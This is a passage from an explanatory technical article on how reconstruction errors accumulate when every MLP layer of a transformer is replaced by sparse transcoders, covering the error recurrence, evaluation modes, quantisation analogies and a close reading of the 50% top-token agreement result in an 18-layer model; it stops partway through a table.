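# Error accumulation when every MLP layer of a transformer is replaced by sparse transcoders

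## What a fully replaced model is

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates one layer of a larger network in a form people can read more easily. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, build transcoders for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The imitation is never perfect. If researchers replace a single layer with its transcoder, the rest of the model is unchanged and the damage is usually modest. If they replace every layer of that kind, each transcoder after the first receives an input that earlier transcoders have already distorted, and it adds an error of its own. This accumulated error matters because researchers use the readable version to explain the original, and if the two behave differently, the explanation may be wrong.

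### The residual stream and the MLP layers

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector, the residual stream, runs through the whole model at its token's position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The layers come in blocks of two. The attention layer goes first and brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Write $r^{\ell}$ for the stream entering block $\ell$, $x^{\ell}$ for the stream after attention and $y^{\ell}$ for the MLP's output. In most models a block then does this:

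$$x^{\ell} = r^{\ell} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(r^{\ell}), \qquad r^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}, \qquad y^{\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

(The attention term also depends on the streams at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. Most models rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, a step called normalisation.)

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An error that enters at layer 3 is therefore still there at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it.

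### Why researchers swap the MLPs

An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Many of them are hard to study individually because they are polysemantic, which means that each one responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

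One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, which writes a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The features are often readable descriptions of what the vector contains, but they don't show how the MLP computed it. Tracing a feature through an MLP layer would still require going through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the result would hold only for the input being examined.

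Transcoders avoid this by replacing the computation itself. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that the direct connection between a transcoder feature in one layer and a feature in a later layer has a fixed strength, which can be calculated from the weights without running the model on any text. The same calculation works for the connection between a token and a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest connections included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", and the feature appears to detect Polish and similar surnames.

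The case against neurons may be weaker than it once seemed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that about half of the active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons. Transcoders are still the standard tool for this kind of work.

### Per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) belongs to one MLP layer. It reads what that layer reads and tries to produce what that layer produces, in two steps:

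$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's direction in the residual stream, and the more the input points along it, the more strongly the feature activates. The function $\sigma$ then sets most activations to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU, which zeroes the negative ones. Many later transcoders use JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a learned threshold, or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest. The second step is the decoder, which multiplies each active feature's output vector by its activation and adds up the results.

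The hidden layer is very wide, but almost all of its features are inactive on a typical token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 16,000 to 256,000 features per layer and a target of 10 to 150 active features on a typical token. The average number of active features per token is called L0.

Training minimises a loss with two parts. In the 2024 version it is

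$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a\|_1$$

where the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises activity. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Some error is therefore part of the bargain from the start, since a transcoder with no error at all would probably need so many active features that nobody could read it.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often spend several layers carrying or amplifying the same piece of information, and a set of PLTs will then contain near-duplicate features in layer after layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do the work of the whole series. Its features still read the stream at one layer, but each of them writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each destination. McDougall and colleagues credit the design to Lindsey and colleagues, who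 proposed it in 2024. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the features at layer $\ell$ have activations

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

and the reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The replacement for layer 3's MLP, for instance, is the sum of three terms, one from the features at each of layers 1, 2 and 3. A PLT has only the layer 3 term.

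All the layers of a CLT train together, on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $i$ indexes the features at a layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off, strengthening an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

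The extra decoders take a lot of memory and compute. For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

In both losses, $x$ and $y$ come from running the original, unmodified model, so each transcoder is never trained on inputs that another transcoder has altered.

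### Replacing everything at once

A fully replaced model is the original transformer with every MLP output replaced by its transcoder reconstruction in the same forward pass, with no correction added. Ameisen and colleagues call it the replacement model. Attention layers keep their original weights and recompute their attention patterns instead of reusing those from the original model.

The residual stream at the first replaced layer is the same as in the original model, so the transcoder receives the kind of input it was trained on. It outputs $\hat{y}^1$ instead of $y^1$, and the difference enters the stream. The next attention layer reads this slightly wrong stream at every position, which may slightly change its attention pattern. The second transcoder then receives an altered input. Its features may activate a little too much or too little, or the wrong ones may cross their thresholds,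 and these errors add to the error it would have made even on a clean input. The combined error passes to the third transcoder, and the process continues through the remaining layers to the final prediction.

The definition also applies outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell, leaves attention and normalisation unchanged, and adds no error terms.

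### The local replacement model

Much published work with transcoders relies on a local replacement model, which behaves very differently from a fully replaced model despite the similar name. Ameisen and colleagues build one to study a single prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$. Then they run the replaced version with the recorded attention and normalisation held fixed and with $e^{\ell}$ added back at each layer as a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same method.

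The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. The first layer's input is correct, so its transcoder output plus the recorded error equals the true MLP output. That makes the second layer's input correct, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The match would be exact even if the transcoders were useless and always output zero, because the recorded error would then be the whole MLP output.

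An exact match here is therefore no evidence that the transcoders work well. Researchers can still use the local model to see how much of a prediction flows through readable features and how much through the unexplained error terms. But the error terms correct the transcoders' errors, so those errors don't accumulate, at least until someone perturbs the model.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers compare the replaced model's next-token predictions with the original's, mostly in one of these ways:

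- **Top-token agreement** is the share of positions at which both models give their highest probability to the same token.
- **Cross-entropy increase** is how much worse the replaced model predicts real text. At each position, take the natural logarithm of the probability the original gave to the token that actually came next, subtract the same quantity for the replaced model, and average. The unit is the nat; an increase of about 0.7 nats means that the probability of the right token has, on a geometric average, halved.
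- **KL divergence** compares the two full sets of probabilities without reference to what came next. It is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the original's distribution and $q$ the replaced model's, and it is zero only if they are identical.

Top-token agreement is easier to understand than KL divergence or cross-entropy increase, but it is also cruder. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The original model gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "fish" 0.1, and the replaced model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The top tokens disagree, yet the KL divergence is only 0.022 nats. If the next word is "cat", the cross-entropy increase at this position is $\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.22$ nats; if it is "dog", the replaced model did better and the increase is −0.22. Now suppose the original gives "cat" 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, while the replaced model gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The top tokens agree,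 but the KL divergence is much larger, about 0.37 nats.

All of them are measured at the end of the model, whereas normalised reconstruction error, also called fraction of variance unexplained, is measured at a single layer. It is the squared error of the transcoder's output divided by the variance (or, in some papers, the squared size) of the true output. Zero is perfect, and in the variance version a score of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. As McDougall and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how an error affects later parts of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore report the two kinds of measure separately, and found that the two kinds can rank methods in opposite orders.

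### Three ways to run the test

The measured damage also depends on how many layers the experimenter replaced and what inputs the transcoders received. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) names the options.

| Evaluation mode | MLP layers replaced | What each transcoder reads |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One at a time | The original model's stream |
| Clean-input | All | The original model's stream |
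| Error-propagating | All | The altered stream |

Single-layer evaluation measures how one transcoder's error propagates through an otherwise intact model, but not how errors from several transcoders combine. In clean-input evaluation, the errors do combine, because every layer's reconstruction feeds into the same final prediction. But each transcoder still produces exactly what it would have produced on its own, because the other transcoders' errors never reach its input.

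Error-propagating evaluation tests the fully replaced model. It is the only mode that can show accumulation in the full sense, where transcoders receive distorted inputs and distort them further. If the same transcoders do much worse in this mode than in clean-input mode, the gap is a fair indication of how much harm the propagated errors do. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a perfect copy of every MLP would score about the same in all three modes. The scores of their own transcoders, trained on a four-layer model, differed widely between modes.

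Early work used the single-layer test. Others had suggested transcoders before 2024 without exploring them in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues trained them on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models and studied them closely. To check fidelity, they replaced one MLP with its transcoder, ran the model on 3.2 million tokens of web text and measured the rise in cross-entropy. By this measure, transcoders did as well as sparse autoencoders or better. However, the circuits they traced ran through transcoders in many layers, and testing one layer at a time gives little evidence of whether the transcoders remain accurate when used together.

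People working with transcoders already knew that substituting several at once degraded a model far more than substituting one. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) observe in *ReSAE* that researchers usually train them one layer at a time, and that replacing several layers together can produce interactions that the single-layer results do not predict. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a CLT. With the largest CLT they had trained, the resulting model's top token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

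## How an error in one layer grows in the layers after it

When the original model and the fully replaced model run on the same text, the difference between their residual streams is zero until the first replaced MLP. After that, the difference changes at every layer, and a short equation describes the change.

### The gap between the two streams

Let $\hat{r}^{\ell}$ and $\hat{x}^{\ell}$ be the replaced model's versions of $r^{\ell}$ and $x^{\ell}$. Let $M^{\ell}$ be the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $T^{\ell}$ its transcoder. The gap entering block $\ell$ is $\delta^{\ell} = \hat{r}^{\ell} - r^{\ell}$. From the block equations given earlier, the gap leaving the block is

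$$\delta^{\ell+1} = \delta^{\ell} + \Delta\text{Attn}^{\ell} + \left[T^{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell}) - M^{\ell}(x^{\ell})\right]$$

where $\Delta\text{Attn}^{\ell}$ is the change in the attention layer's output caused by its altered input. Adding and subtracting $T^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$ splits the last term in two:

$$T^{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell}) - M^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \underbrace{T^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) - M^{\ell}(x^{\ell})}_{\text{fresh error}} + \underbrace{T^{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell}) - T^{\ell}(x^{\ell})}_{\text{response to inherited error}}$$

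The fresh error is what the transcoder gets wrong on the original model's own input. With its sign reversed, it is the $e^{\ell}$ that the local replacement model adds back. The response is how far the transcoder's output moves because its input has moved. In the clean-input evaluation that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, $\hat{x}^{\ell}$ never reaches the transcoder, so the response is zero. (In a cross-layer transcoder, $T^{\ell}$ also depends on the streams at earlier layers, a complication for a later section.)

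The original MLP's output would also change if its input changed from $x^{\ell}$ to $\hat{x}^{\ell}$, so a change in the transcoder's output is not in itself an error. But the transcoder's output may change by a different amount or in a different direction. Training compares the two only on clean inputs, and functions that agree closely on every input in a dataset can still behave differently when an input moves in a direction in which the dataset hardly varies.

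### Adding up the layers

If the inherited error is small, the changes in the attention and transcoder outputs are roughly proportional to it. The recurrence then becomes linear:

$$\delta^{\ell+1} \approx G^{\ell}\,\delta^{\ell} + f^{\ell}, \qquad G^{\ell} = (I + J_T^{\ell})(I + J_A^{\ell})$$

Here $f^{\ell}$ is the fresh error, and $J_A^{\ell}$ and $J_T^{\ell}$ are the Jacobians (matrices of first derivatives) of the attention layer and the transcoder. The identity matrices $I$ appear because the residual stream carries the old error forward even if no layer responds to it. Attention moves errors between token positions, so strictly $\delta$ has to include the gaps at all positions.

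Starting from $\delta^{1} = 0$, the first steps are $\delta^{2} = f^{1}$, then $\delta^{3} = G^{2}f^{1} + f^{2}$, then $\delta^{4} = G^{3}G^{2}f^{1} + G^{3}f^{2} + f^{3}$. After all $L$ layers,

$$\delta^{L+1} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} G^{L}G^{L-1}\cdots G^{\ell+1} f^{\ell}$$

The final gap between the original model and the model with transcoders is the sum of the new errors each transcoder introduces, after each error has passed through every later layer. In a model with $L$ layers, the error introduced at layer $\ell$ passes through $L-\ell$ later layers.

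Researchers have found the same structure in other small errors. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, studied the rounding errors of transformers run in low-precision arithmetic. Baek's bound on the final error multiplies each layer's local error by the product of $(1+\rho_k)$ over the later layers, then sums the results. Here $\rho_k$ is the largest ratio of the size of layer $k$'s response to the size of a small change in its input. On GPT-2, a practical score based on this formula correlated positively with the true error in all 18 test runs and did better than a version without the product in 17 of them. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a similar bound for models with rounded weights.

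These bounds assume the worst, which is that each layer's response points the same way as the error that caused it. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the exact expression for one residual layer with Jacobian $J$:

$$\|(I+J)\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \|J\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta^{\top}J\delta$$

Suppose a layer's response to an error is a tenth as long as the error itself. The error grows by a factor of 1.1 if the response points the same way, shrinks to 0.9 times its length if the response points the opposite way, and grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, if the response is at right angles. Whether an error grows therefore depends on the direction of the layer's response, not on its size alone.

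### A worked example with 17 layers

Take 17 replaced MLPs, the number in the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, whose first layer has no MLP. Let each transcoder add a fresh error of length 1, and let every layer multiply the length of the inherited error by the same gain $g$. Two extreme cases are easy to calculate. If the fresh errors all point the same way, their lengths add:

$$1 + g + g^2 + \cdots + g^{16}$$

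If they are independent, with no preferred direction, they are close to perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. Their squared lengths add instead, and the total is about

$$\sqrt{1 + g^2 + g^4 + \cdots + g^{32}}$$

| Gain per layer | Total if independent | Total if aligned | What the first layer's error becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 4.1 | 17 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 10.8 | 40.5 | 4.6 |

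The same 17 fresh errors can leave a total of 2.3 or 40.5, depending on the gain and on how closely the errors align. When they align, a gain of 0.9 keeps the total below 10 because old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive, while at 1.1 the total grows without limit as layers are added. A higher gain also gives early layers more weight: in the aligned case, the first eight layers account for about two thirds of the total at 1.1 and about a quarter at 0.9.

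The fresh errors could also partly cancel, in which case the total would be smaller than in either column.

### What real gains look like

The example assumes the same gain in every layer and direction, but in real models the gain varies with both. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. In the first five layers of Llama, the gain in the most stretched direction was around a million times the gain in the most compressed one. In the middle layers the ratio was only 100 to 1,000.

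They then multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers together, which gives the effect of an early disturbance on the final stream. By their measure of effective rank, only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survived to the end. Training seems to create this bottleneck, since the effective rank in OLMo was about 326 before training and about 42 after. An early error along one of the surviving directions can change the output a lot, while an error of the same size in another direction may barely affect it.

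They also found that the directions one layer writes to most strongly align only slightly better than chance with the directions the next layer reads from most strongly. The worst-case bounds therefore probably overstate error growth considerably, because they multiply together the largest gain of every layer.

The angle between old and new errors also matters, and the best measurements of it come from quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Each quantised layer is a slightly wrong copy of the original, so the same recurrence applies. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of the 64-layer Qwen3-32B and a randomly initialised copy to four bits, then followed the gap through each model. The two sets of weights were almost equally inaccurate after rounding, but the final gap, relative to the size of the stream,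 was 6.7 times larger in the untrained model. In that model, the length of the gap grew roughly as depth to the power 0.8, which is between the power of 0.5 expected for independent errors at gain 1 and the power of 1 expected for aligned errors.

In the trained model, the change in each block's output tended to oppose the error already in the stream. Over the whole model, this cancelled 63% of the growth in squared relative error that the blocks would otherwise have caused. Chen and colleagues then ran a modified version in which the new errors in blocks 17 to 48 kept their lengths but could no longer oppose the old ones, and the final relative error nearly tripled. When they reversed the opposing errors, it rose more than eightfold.

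Nearly all of the opposition came from how the blocks responded to inherited error, rather than from the fresh error. A quantised MLP still responds to a disturbed input much as the original does, but a transcoder might not, so it is doubtful that a model with every MLP replaced by a transcoder gets the same protection.

Sparsity is another reason to doubt that a replaced model still corrects its own errors. As long as no feature switches on or off, a transcoder with 50 active features responds only to the parts of an error that lie along those features' 50 encoder directions. The rest of the error stays in the residual stream, uncorrected by the transcoder. The original MLP has thousands of neurons and can respond to errors in many more directions. Some self-correction may well remain, though, because Chen and colleagues measured whole blocks, including attention, and the attention layers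 in a replaced model keep their weights.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a less drastic replacement. It replaces a derived model's MLPs with those of its base model, and trains a transcoder at each layer to supply only the difference. Each layer therefore still has a complete MLP that responds to errors from earlier layers, alongside the sparse transcoder.

Gains also depend on the model's size. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, rounded Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to three bits and fitted the recurrence

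$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_{\ell}R_{\ell} + Q_{\ell}$$

where $R_{\ell}$ is the squared length of the gap divided by the squared length of the stream, $G_{\ell}$ is now a single number, and $Q_{\ell}$ is the fresh contribution. In the early, middle and late thirds of the models alike, most of the error was inherited. The smaller models amplified it steadily through their middle layers. The larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly, and they introduced less fresh error as well.

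When Zhou and colleagues ran the recurrence forward from the first layer, its predictions closely matched the observed errors. This is a fairly weak test because they had measured the gains in the same models, but it does show that the leftover term, the interaction between fresh and inherited error, is small. This may not hold for transcoders, which have larger errors and hard thresholds.

### Features that switch on or off

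The linear recurrence assumes that a small change in input produces a small change in output. JumpReLU and TopK transcoders break this assumption.

Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2.0 and a score of 2.1 on the clean input, so the transcoder adds 2.1 times the feature's output vector. If an error from an earlier layer lowers the score to 1.9, the activation falls to zero, whereas a linear approximation predicts a fall of only 0.2. An error that pushes an inactive feature over its threshold causes a similar jump in the other direction. In a TopK transcoder, when a feature drops out, another takes its place, so one small error removes a correct contribution and adds a wrong one. In all these cases the next layer receives a much larger error, which may push some of its own features across their thresholds.

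Features that score just above the cutoff are the most likely to be lost to accumulated error. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested this in sparse autoencoders by paraphrasing the input text, which changes the activations but not the meaning. The closer a feature had been to the cutoff, the more often it dropped out. In the paper's TopK autoencoders, rare features were often close to the cutoff. If transcoders are similar, accumulated error would tend to remove rarer features first.

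Disturbances can also change how many features are active. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), JumpReLU autoencoders trained with noise added before the threshold had a target of 256 active features. At the two highest noise levels they had only 122 and 203, because the noise pushed scores below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. The problem is harder in one respect for a fully replaced model, because its thresholds were fixed before any inherited error arrived and cannot adjust.

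Thresholds can also protect against errors. An inactive feature contributes exactly zero as long as the error in its input is too small to activate it. Most features are inactive on any given token, so a transcoder filters out many small errors completely. The linear approximation is good while errors are too small to switch any features on or off, but it can fail abruptly once features switch.

### Inputs outside the training data

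Ameisen and colleagues call the altered inputs in their replacement model "off-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The farther the altered stream drifts, the less well the transcoders' accuracy on clean inputs predicts their accuracy in use. A transcoder with a small error on clean inputs can have a large error on the altered input $\hat{x}^{\ell}$.

Other methods that replace or approximate layers have the same problem. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) replaces the layers of a network with new parts and compares several training schedules. Fitting each part separately to the original network's activations prevents errors from building up during training, but the parts receive unfamiliar inputs once they run together. Fitting them in order, with the earlier ones frozen, lets errors in the early parts pass forward to the later ones. The paper's preferred schedule keeps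 training all the earlier replacements whenever a new one is added. For quantised models, *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* describes fitting each layer on the outputs of the layers already quantised, which takes less compute and lets the layer compensate for part of their error.

Unfamiliar inputs may also raise the layers' gains. *Later Is Better* (2026) found that a 12-layer vision transformer amplified random disturbances most when they entered early, and attributed this to the gains multiplying from layer to layer. If an unusual input raises every layer's maximum gain by 5%, the upper limit on an error's growth rises by 5% when the error has one layer left to cross, and more than doubles when it has 16 left.

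### Normalisation and the growing stream

Normalisation divides the stream by its length, or something close to it, so the layers respond to the error's size relative to the stream. An error of length 1 in a stream of length 20 is a 5% disturbance. If later layers lengthen the stream to 100 without changing the error, the disturbance falls to 1%.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of changes in the stream's length separately from the opposition between old and new errors. In Qwen3-32B, these changes cancelled a further 18% of the growth in squared relative error, mostly in the later blocks. Zhou and colleagues' gains also include this effect, because their $R_{\ell}$ is relative to the stream. A gain below 1 therefore does not prove that the error itself has become shorter. For example, if the stream grows by 5% across a block while the error keeps its length, $G_{\ell}$ is $1/1.05^2$,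 or about 0.91.

When the residual stream grows, an earlier error may become smaller relative to it, depending on what caused the growth. New information in other directions dilutes the error. But layers also amplify existing information by reading a direction and writing more along it. A layer that doubles a signal this way also doubles any error in that signal, so the relative error stays the same. Several amplifying layers in a row can therefore preserve an early error through much of the model.

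If an error changes only the length of the residual stream, not its direction, normalisation removes it from the layer's input by dividing by that length. *Chaos in reason* points out that the residual connection still carries this error forward.

Normalisation spreads other errors to components that the transcoders reproduced perfectly. If the transcoders fail to reproduce one large component and the residual stream vector ends up 10% too short, normalisation scales up everything that remains by about 11%. Features in the next layer that are unrelated to the missing component may then cross their thresholds.

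The local replacement model avoids this by fixing the normalisation factors in advance, but this makes it behave less like the original model when someone disturbs it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why disturbances in their local model often had effects of the wrong size, even when the direction was roughly right.

### Are dictionary errors worse than random ones?

An error in the final stream harms the prediction only to the extent that it changes the token scores. The model scores each token by comparing the stream with a fixed output vector for that token, so an error at right angles to the vector has little effect on the score. Chen and colleagues found that quantisation rotated the final stream of Qwen3-32B by about 12.5 degrees on average, but changed its angle to a typical output vector by only 0.16 degrees. The top token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the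 dataset. Their theory predicts about this much protection if the rotation is in a random direction. Errors in a systematic direction might be more harmful.

Some evidence from 2024 suggested that the errors of sparse autoencoders were harmful in this way. Wes Gurnee replaced an activation vector in GPT-2 small with its autoencoder reconstruction, and compared the effect with that of moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on about two million tokens and confirmed the result.

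Gurnee's noise was equally strong in all directions, whereas real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim took the difference between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and scaled it to the length of the autoencoder's error. This removed most of the difference in harm between the noise and the autoencoder's error. At layer 6 the two were almost equally harmful, though the results varied considerably between layers.

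Sparse-dictionary errors are worse than unstructured noise, but perhaps no worse than other errors that resemble real activations. This makes sense if the model is most sensitive to changes in the directions along which its activations normally vary.

Lee and Heimersheim also increased the length of the disturbances step by step. The predictions typically changed little at first, then began to change steadily. Several errors that are harmless individually could therefore be harmful together if their sum is long enough.

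Training can influence which directions the errors take. An end-to-end sparse autoencoder is trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation vector. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that such autoencoders reproduce the direction of the activations much less accurately than ordinary ones that harm the predictions about equally. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found, for MLP replacements, that adding terms to their pruned-neuron model reduced its reconstruction error but not its KL divergence. Some error evidently goes into directions that don't affect later layers.

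It is harder to say whether errors in successive layers point the same way. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear formula could predict an autoencoder's error from its input in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the vector's squared length. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

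If transcoders behave like these autoencoders, the independent column of the worked example oversimplifies. Neighbouring layers receive similar inputs from the residual stream, so their transcoders would tend to make large errors on the same tokens. Those errors could add up or cancel, depending on their directions, which measurements of single autoencoders don't determine.

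## An 18-layer language model in which half of the top tokens match

The recurrence describes how errors grow from layer to layer, but not how much they harm a real model's predictions. The best-known measurement of that harm is by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, published in March 2025. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model at once, their best version had the same top token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were far from a random sample of text, so this number is easy to misread.

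### The model and its transcoders

The original is a small research model that Anthropic calls 18L. It was pretrained to predict text but never went through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It has 17 MLPs to replace.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features in total across all layers. They trained the largest on about 3 billion tokens. All the transcoders were trained only on activations from the unmodified model, but they were tested on a residual stream that already contained errors from earlier layers.

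### What the 50% is a share of

The prompts are short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. Each passage stops just before a target token, where the team compared the two models' top tokens. One prompt, apparently from a patent, ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the target is "coupled". Another, about students who stay to work in a lab, ends with "over the", and the target is "summer".

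Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts and targets at random, but kept only those where the original model predicted the target correctly and gave it a probability below 80%. They set the 80% limit to filter out what they call "boring" tokens, presumably ones like the second half of a common word, which almost any model would get right.

The original model predicts every target in this test correctly by construction, so the replaced model's agreement with the original is also its accuracy. The replaced model predicts the correct token half the time.

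The 50% is therefore an average over only the tokens that pass the filter. The two groups of tokens that the filter excludes would probably pull the average in opposite directions.

Consider the tokens on which the original is at least 80% confident. No rival token can then have a probability above 20%. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. The top token therefore leads every rival by at least

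$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

and the accumulated error has to close that whole lead to change the answer. On the tokens that the test keeps, the lead can be close to zero. For example, a target with a probability of 35% might have a rival at 34%. Agreement on the confident tokens is almost certainly higher than 50%.

The filter also leaves out the tokens that the original model got wrong. When a model's top prediction is wrong, several candidates often have similar probabilities, so a small error can easily reorder them. Agreement on these tokens is probably lower than 50%.

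Suppose that the model is confident at 30% of positions in ordinary text, that 25% would pass the filter, and that 45% are mistakes made with less than 80% confidence. If agreement is 95% on the confident positions, 50% on those that pass and 35% on the mistakes, the average over all text is 57%. If the rates are 85%, 50% and 20%, the average is 47%. Only the 50% agreement rate was measured, so the published result is compatible with either average.

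The filter can also lower a model's score even if it predicts text as well as the original. When a model is right without being sure, it is partly lucky. A second language model, just as good as the original but trained separately, would miss some of the targets and get other tokens right that the original missed. The test would count its misses but leave out the tokens that only it got right. A perfect copy would score 100%, but a score of 50% doesn't mean that the replaced model has lost half of the original's ability to predict text.

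The 50% is also hard to compare with results for other models, even with the same filter, because which tokens count depends on the original model's confidence. A stronger model would be more than 80% confident on many tokens that a weaker model gets right but is unsure about, so those tokens would drop out of the stronger model's test and harder ones would take their place.

Most other papers don't use this filter, and their evaluation mode may differ too. Citations of the result tend to omit these details. For instance, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports it as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, which sounds like a rate for ordinary text.

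### More features, per-layer transcoders and neurons

Agreement rose with the number of features. Ameisen and colleagues give a percentage only for their largest CLT, which reached 50%. The larger CLTs also trained for more steps, so the improvement reflects both size and training. The sparsity penalty was the same at every size, and L0 stayed roughly constant while the reconstruction error fell, so the improvement didn't come from activating more features on each token.

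The team ran the same test on sets of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with up to 10 million features in total, and these agreed with the original model less often than the CLTs did. The comparison favours CLTs in one respect, because in a model with 17 MLPs a CLT has about nine times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. With equal training compute, the team found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others.

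The other baseline uses the original neurons instead of a transcoder and sets every activation below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is low enough, nothing changes and the match is perfect. Raising the threshold leaves fewer neurons active and makes the match worse, but a neuron's strong activations are easier to interpret than its weak ones.

To compare the methods fairly, the team looked for the threshold at which neurons became about as interpretable as transcoder features. They measured interpretability with two tests, using Anthropic's model Claude as the judge. In the first, they showed Claude passages that strongly activated each of two features and asked which feature a new passage belonged to. In the second, they showed it two prompts that differed in one important respect and asked which had activated a given feature.

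At the matching threshold, using the neurons damaged the model's behaviour significantly more than using either kind of transcoder. This baseline makes it easier to see why Ameisen and colleagues call their 50% match remarkable.

### The error at each layer

The 10-million-feature CLT looks much better one layer at a time. Its normalised reconstruction error, averaged over the layers, was about 11.5%, with an average of only 88 features active per token (its L0).

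But 11.5% is a squared error, so the length of the error is roughly $\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$ of the length of what the transcoder has to reproduce. Every forward pass has 17 such errors.

The combined harm from the errors depends on their directions. Suppose there are 17 MLP outputs of length 1 and 17 errors of length 0.34, and later layers pass them all on unchanged.

| Directions | Sum of outputs | Sum of errors | Relative error |
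|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs at right angles, errors at right angles | 4.1 | 1.4 | 34% |
| Outputs at right angles, errors aligned | 4.1 | 5.8 | 140% |
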